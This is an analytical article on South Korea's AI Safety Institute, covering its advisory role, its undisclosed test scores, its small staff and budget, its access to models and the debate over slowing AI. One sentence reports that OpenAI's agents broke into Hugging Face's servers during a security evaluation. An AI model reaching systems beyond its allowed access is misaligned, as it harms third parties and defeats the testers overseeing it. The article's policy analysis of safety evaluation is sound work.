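On the institute's opening day, Kim told reporters it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to Asia Economy. In January 2025 he told The Asia Business Daily that he would act as a "Sherpa" for companies that wanted to offer AI services worldwide. The institute also calls itself a "Sherpa".

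Kim was more precise in November 2026, when he told 김 that the institute neither licenses nor stops releases. It assesses the risks and supplies evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. If the institute found that a new model could break into company networks with little human help, it could warn the developer and the ministry, but only the government could order the developer to stop.

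This arrangement is practical because companies are probably more willing to show their weaknesses to a body that cannot punish them. But an institute that promises to help companies enter foreign markets may find it awkward to publish bad news about them.

In an interview with 박 on 1 December 2026, Jeon Chang-bae called for a stronger body at the top of government, proposing a National AI Ethics Committee under the Prime Minister's Office to direct policy. His main example was a scandal over AI cheating in exams. He said that the education authorities had met in July without agreeing on any real measures, and that the government had acted only a week before the university entrance exam. He also called the penalties in the AI Basic Act too light compared with those in the European Union.

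Jeon's claim that South Korea regulates AI less than the United States or China is not well supported. He cited American state rules on chatbots for children and Chinese rules on labelling deepfakes, which are too narrow to settle the comparison. His remedies are fairly mild. He would start with guidelines that carry no penalties and use the law where those fail, for example by banning exam cheats for ten years or requiring smart glasses to show a light when they are on.

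The two positions are compatible. Jeon's committee could use the institute's tests as evidence for decisions that Kim says fall outside the institute's role. Jeon and Kim also hold senior posts in the same association. The new committee's relationship to the National AI Strategy Committee, which already helps coordinate AI policy across government, is harder to settle. The Strategy Committee also aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, which is an argument for giving safety decisions to a different body.

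By August 2026 the institute had tested only models that were already public, so its advice had little chance to affect a release. There appears to be no known case of a company restricting a model because of the institute's findings. One such case would considerably strengthen Kim's position. Jeon would have the better argument if a developer ignored a serious warning and the government did nothing.

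### Secrecy or disclosure

In January 2025 the institute planned to keep its evaluation results confidential. The Asia Business Daily gave no explicit reason, but Kim mentioned differing criteria and tools in the same interview, which may explain the plan. If two institutes can reach different results for the same model, publishing a low score may harm a company because of a flaw in the test.

ZDNet Korea reported a less flattering explanation in June 2026. Unnamed people in the industry thought the institute was reluctant to reveal the gap between leading foreign models and Korean ones, including those in the Independent AI Foundation Model project. This is speculation, but the science ministry, which set up the institute, also runs that competition and so has an interest in how the Korean models look.

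In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 models it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gave the subjects of the tests but not the results. ZDNet Korea attributed much of the doubt about the institute's role to this caution about disclosure. In August the ministry still gave the total as 42, so either the ministry reused the May figure or the institute had finished testing no new models since April.

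In June, Kim said the institute would publish as much as possible of its future evaluations unless the company involved refused, and might omit some models' names on request. The institute had just released its detailed report on the agent tests with Singapore. Its only earlier result of this kind for a named model was the Kanana evaluation, done with the Telecommunications Technology Association, a Korean standards and testing body.

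Little seems to have followed, and Kim gave no scores when he listed the institute's achievements in November.

The right of refusal is a serious weakness in the new policy, because companies with bad results have the most reason to use it. If the institute tested ten models and the developers of the three that did badly refused publication, the public would see only the seven good results. The institute could reduce this problem by publishing a list of refusals. It could also drop the right of refusal for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without the developer's help.

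It is reasonable to withhold some details, such as instructions for getting around a model's safeguards, which would help attackers. But that does not justify withholding every score. Kim cited the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's July 2026 test of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example of the United States publishing its results. However, a government can more easily criticise a rival country's model than one it has paid for.

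The foundation model project would therefore be a good test of Kim's policy, because the government sets the competition's rules and could require entrants to consent to publication. If the remaining teams' safety scores are still not published, the promise of June 2026 will not have changed much.

### Staff, money and independence

On 28 September 2026 Lee Jeong-heon, a Democratic Party member of the National Assembly's science committee, released figures from the ministry and the institute. The evaluation office had seven staff: one dealt with law and norms, and six tested models for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The table gives the figures that 김 reported for South Korea and three other countries.

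| Country | Current staff | Planned staff | Budget | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 6 technical evaluators | No figure | 8.9 billion won | 5 GPU servers, 2 of them rented |
| Britain | About 200 in total, over 100 of them technical | No figure | About 121.6 billion won | Priority access to national computing resources worth £1.5 billion |
| United States | 34 in related work | 80 | About 23.2 billion won | No figure |
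| Japan | 31 | 60 in 2026, 200 in the long term | Over 80 billion won | No figure |

Comparing South Korea's six with Britain's 200 would be misleading, because the six are the technical staff of one office and the 200 are the staff of a whole institute. Kim told the Seoul seminar on 1 October that his institute had just over 20 regular staff, 김 reported. Britain therefore has about ten times as many staff in total. The gap in technical staff looks wider, at more than 100 to six, but Britain's figure probably includes researchers who do not run evaluations, while South Korea's leaves out the institute's research section. It is unclear exactly which staff the American and Japanese figures cover.

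Kim said at the seminar that Britain had about 200 people in evaluation alone, but the September figures suggest that the whole British institute had about that many.

The budget figures are easier to compare, although the institutes do not all have the same duties. Britain spends almost 14 times as much on its institute as South Korea does, and the United States about 2.6 times as much. In October 2025 Kim told Yoo that the institute would use sharply increased funding in 2026 to expand its testing. The 8.9 billion won presumably already includes that increase.

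Staffing has been a problem from the start. According to Asia Economy, the institute opened with eight people seconded from ETRI and planned to expand to 18 by January 2025 and eventually to about 30. Britain's institute then had about 130 people, with salaries reportedly reaching 200 million won a year. Almost two years later, the Korean institute's regular staff was still well short of 30, while Britain's had grown by about 70.

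Lee's office also said that five GPU servers were too few to properly test models with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Rough arithmetic supports this. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory just to load. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has 640 gigabytes, so one copy of the model would need two such servers. The institute's servers may have more or less memory. The limit matters most for open-weight models, which the institute has to run itself, since closed models usually run on their developers' computers.

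Lee wants the Assembly to amend the AI Basic Act to make the institute legally independent, with its own budget and control over hiring. He argues that being part of ETRI makes it harder to recruit specialists and evaluate models independently. Control over hiring could help the institute offer better salaries, but only if its budget also grew. Leaving ETRI would not make the institute independent of the science ministry if the ministry still funded it and appointed its director. An independent board and a budget guaranteed for several years would do more to protect unwelcome findings.

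Kim does not appear to have said publicly whether he supports Lee's proposal. He told 김 in September that Britain led the world in evaluation and that South Korea was working to catch up. In November he said the institute could not do every evaluation itself. He wants specialist companies to take on particular fields, because testing whether a model helps people make dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it gets teenagers addicted.

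South Korea may not have enough such specialists. Park Ji-hwan, head of the AI reliability company ThinkforBL, said that the country had programmes to train people in AI, semiconductors and security, but none with a full curriculum in AI reliability. His company runs courses in the field, so it would benefit from more demand for them. Companies paid by AI developers to assess their systems would also need some protection from pressure to give favourable results.

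Kim has also asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. It would have the equipment and tools to run AI systems but no connection to outside networks, so that a mistake during a test could not spread. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers during a security evaluation, which is a strong argument for such a facility. But an agent that normally uses the web, email and online payments needs realistic copies of them inside the facility, or testers will learn little about how it behaves outside.

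### Access to unreleased models

Even a much larger institute would need developers to give it access to their models. Kim told 김 in November that obtaining this access was one of the main tasks ahead, since companies do not grant it just because evaluators want to test something. He thinks South Korea needs diplomacy and new rules as well as better evaluators.

The institute and the ministry have made a start by reaching agreements with AI companies. Besides those with OpenAI and Anthropic, the ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026, covering discussions on safety frameworks and test methods. Under the OpenAI agreement, the institute is to use its own Korean-language data in joint tests for safety and false answers. The published accounts of these agreements contain no mention of a right to test models before release, and Kim still described access as a problem five months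 after the OpenAI agreement.

Kim's call for new rules is also hard to reconcile with his view of the institute as a partner. If the law required developers to hand over a model before release, companies would reasonably regard the institute as having regulatory power, even if somebody else made the final decision. If access remained voluntary, a developer could refuse whenever it expected a bad result. Kim has not said which he would choose. The best evidence that he does not need a legal power would be a voluntary test of a major foreign model before its release, with time for the developer to fix what the institute found.

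### South Korea as an evaluator between the United States and China

In September 2026 Kim said that South Korea would be willing to evaluate AI systems if the United States and China needed a third country to do it. He called this a hope and said South Korea would first need frontier AI technology and the ability to evaluate it.

The idea came up as the United States and China began to discuss AI safety before a summit. The United States had proposed that each country tell the other about serious AI accidents, and China had not yet given a clear answer. Even if they agreed, neither could easily check the other's reports, because neither country would be likely to let the other's inspectors examine its most advanced models.

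Kim suggested that AI might eventually have an international control system like the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the treaty is not a close precedent, because it requires inspections mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. The recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily. Kim's scenario would need those two countries, the leading AI powers, to open their systems to outsiders. AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material, because a developer can copy a model or change it after the test.

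China might also doubt South Korea's neutrality, given its alliance with the United States and its agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and the American-owned Google DeepMind. A group of countries could be more acceptable than South Korea alone. Kim seems open to this. In August he told the British officials who coordinate the international network that South Korea would take an active part in the institutes' joint evaluations.

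Park Ji-hwan thinks South Korea needs practical experience to gain influence. He compared AI standards to the blood pressure threshold for treatment, which doctors set through long clinical experience. He argued that nobody yet has enough data on how often AI causes particular problems in real use, so standards devised at a desk are unlikely to be right the first time. He wants South Korea to test international standards in its industries and public services and report what fails.

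Jeon Jong-hong, who works on standards at ETRI, said that OpenAI and Anthropic often use the word "standard", but that writing a document does not give it authority. An international standard needs a public procedure and agreement. He was criticizing the companies, but the same applies to the institute. Even excellent Korean tests would not bind anyone in the United States or China unless both governments had already accepted the method.

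Kim's more modest aim is for other countries to accept South Korea's safety test results, so that companies need not repeat similar tests in each market. He said that Korean evaluations should not add to companies' burdens, and the institute plans to align its criteria and methods with those of other leading countries. The joint test with Singapore showed that this will be difficult.

Starting with one narrow test and one partner would make sense. If Singapore accepted a Korean result on data leaks without repeating the test, that would be real progress towards mutual recognition. A role between the United States and China would still be a long way off, and depends mostly on whether those two countries want an outside evaluator.

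### Whether to slow AI development

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed pacing the development of frontier AI to give safety measures time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea, according to iNews24. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, replied on 16 September that his country could not risk slowing down. He called for "speed responsibility", meaning that safety measures should speed up along with development. He considered slowing down a different matter for a country trying to catch up than for one in the lead.

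The National AI Strategy Committee took a similar position at its seminar in Seoul on 1 October. Lee Won-tae, who chairs its security committee, said that checks, incident reporting and the ability to recover from accidents should improve faster than the risks grow. Ha Jung-woo, now the strategy committee's full-time vice-chair, accepted that AI had become more dangerous but emphasised becoming a leading country, according to Electronic Times.

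Kim Sung-hoon, chief executive of the Korean AI developer Upstage, went further, saying that South Korea would be left crawling on the floor if it stopped along with everyone else, and that it should move quickly but safely towards self-improving superintelligence. iNews24 reported that he would consider slowing down only after South Korea had such technology. But the danger that Amodei wants time to prepare for might already have arrived by then.

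The case against South Korea slowing down alone is much stronger. American and Chinese companies would continue, so the world would be little safer and South Korea would depend more on foreign models. This reasoning does not apply to a slowdown that the leading countries agree on and can verify. The seminar is weak evidence of what Korean experts in general think, since three of the six panelists held senior posts at AI companies and nobody in the reports argued for a slower pace.

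One panellist, Choi Dae-seon, who heads an AI safety research centre at Soongsil University, said the current rules were not enough for frontier AI because they are based on how people use a model or on the computing power behind it. In his experiment, a model became much better at cybersecurity tasks when he combined it with an agent. A test of the model alone would have understated the risk, so Choi wants evaluators to test the whole system.

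Kim Myung-joo took part in the seminar's panel discussion, according to 김, and a photograph shows him on the panel. The reports mention his comments on staffing and on a meeting the following week, where the heads of nine countries' AI safety institutes were to discuss standards, verification and incidents. They do not quote him for or against slowing down, so his presence is not evidence that he opposed it.

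In November, in his clearest public statement on the subject, he said it was necessary to check whether safety systems matched the speed of development. Evaluation results should then help decide whether a model was ready for release or needed limits on dangerous functions. This is close to "speed responsibility", but it accepts that safety may have fallen behind and a product may have to wait. Such a delay would apply to one unsafe product, which is very different from slowing the whole field.

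Neither Kim nor the government has said how to measure whether safety is keeping up. A simple start would be to publish the number of days between each model's release and the institute's evaluation of it. To keep up in any useful sense, the institute would have to finish its tests before release.
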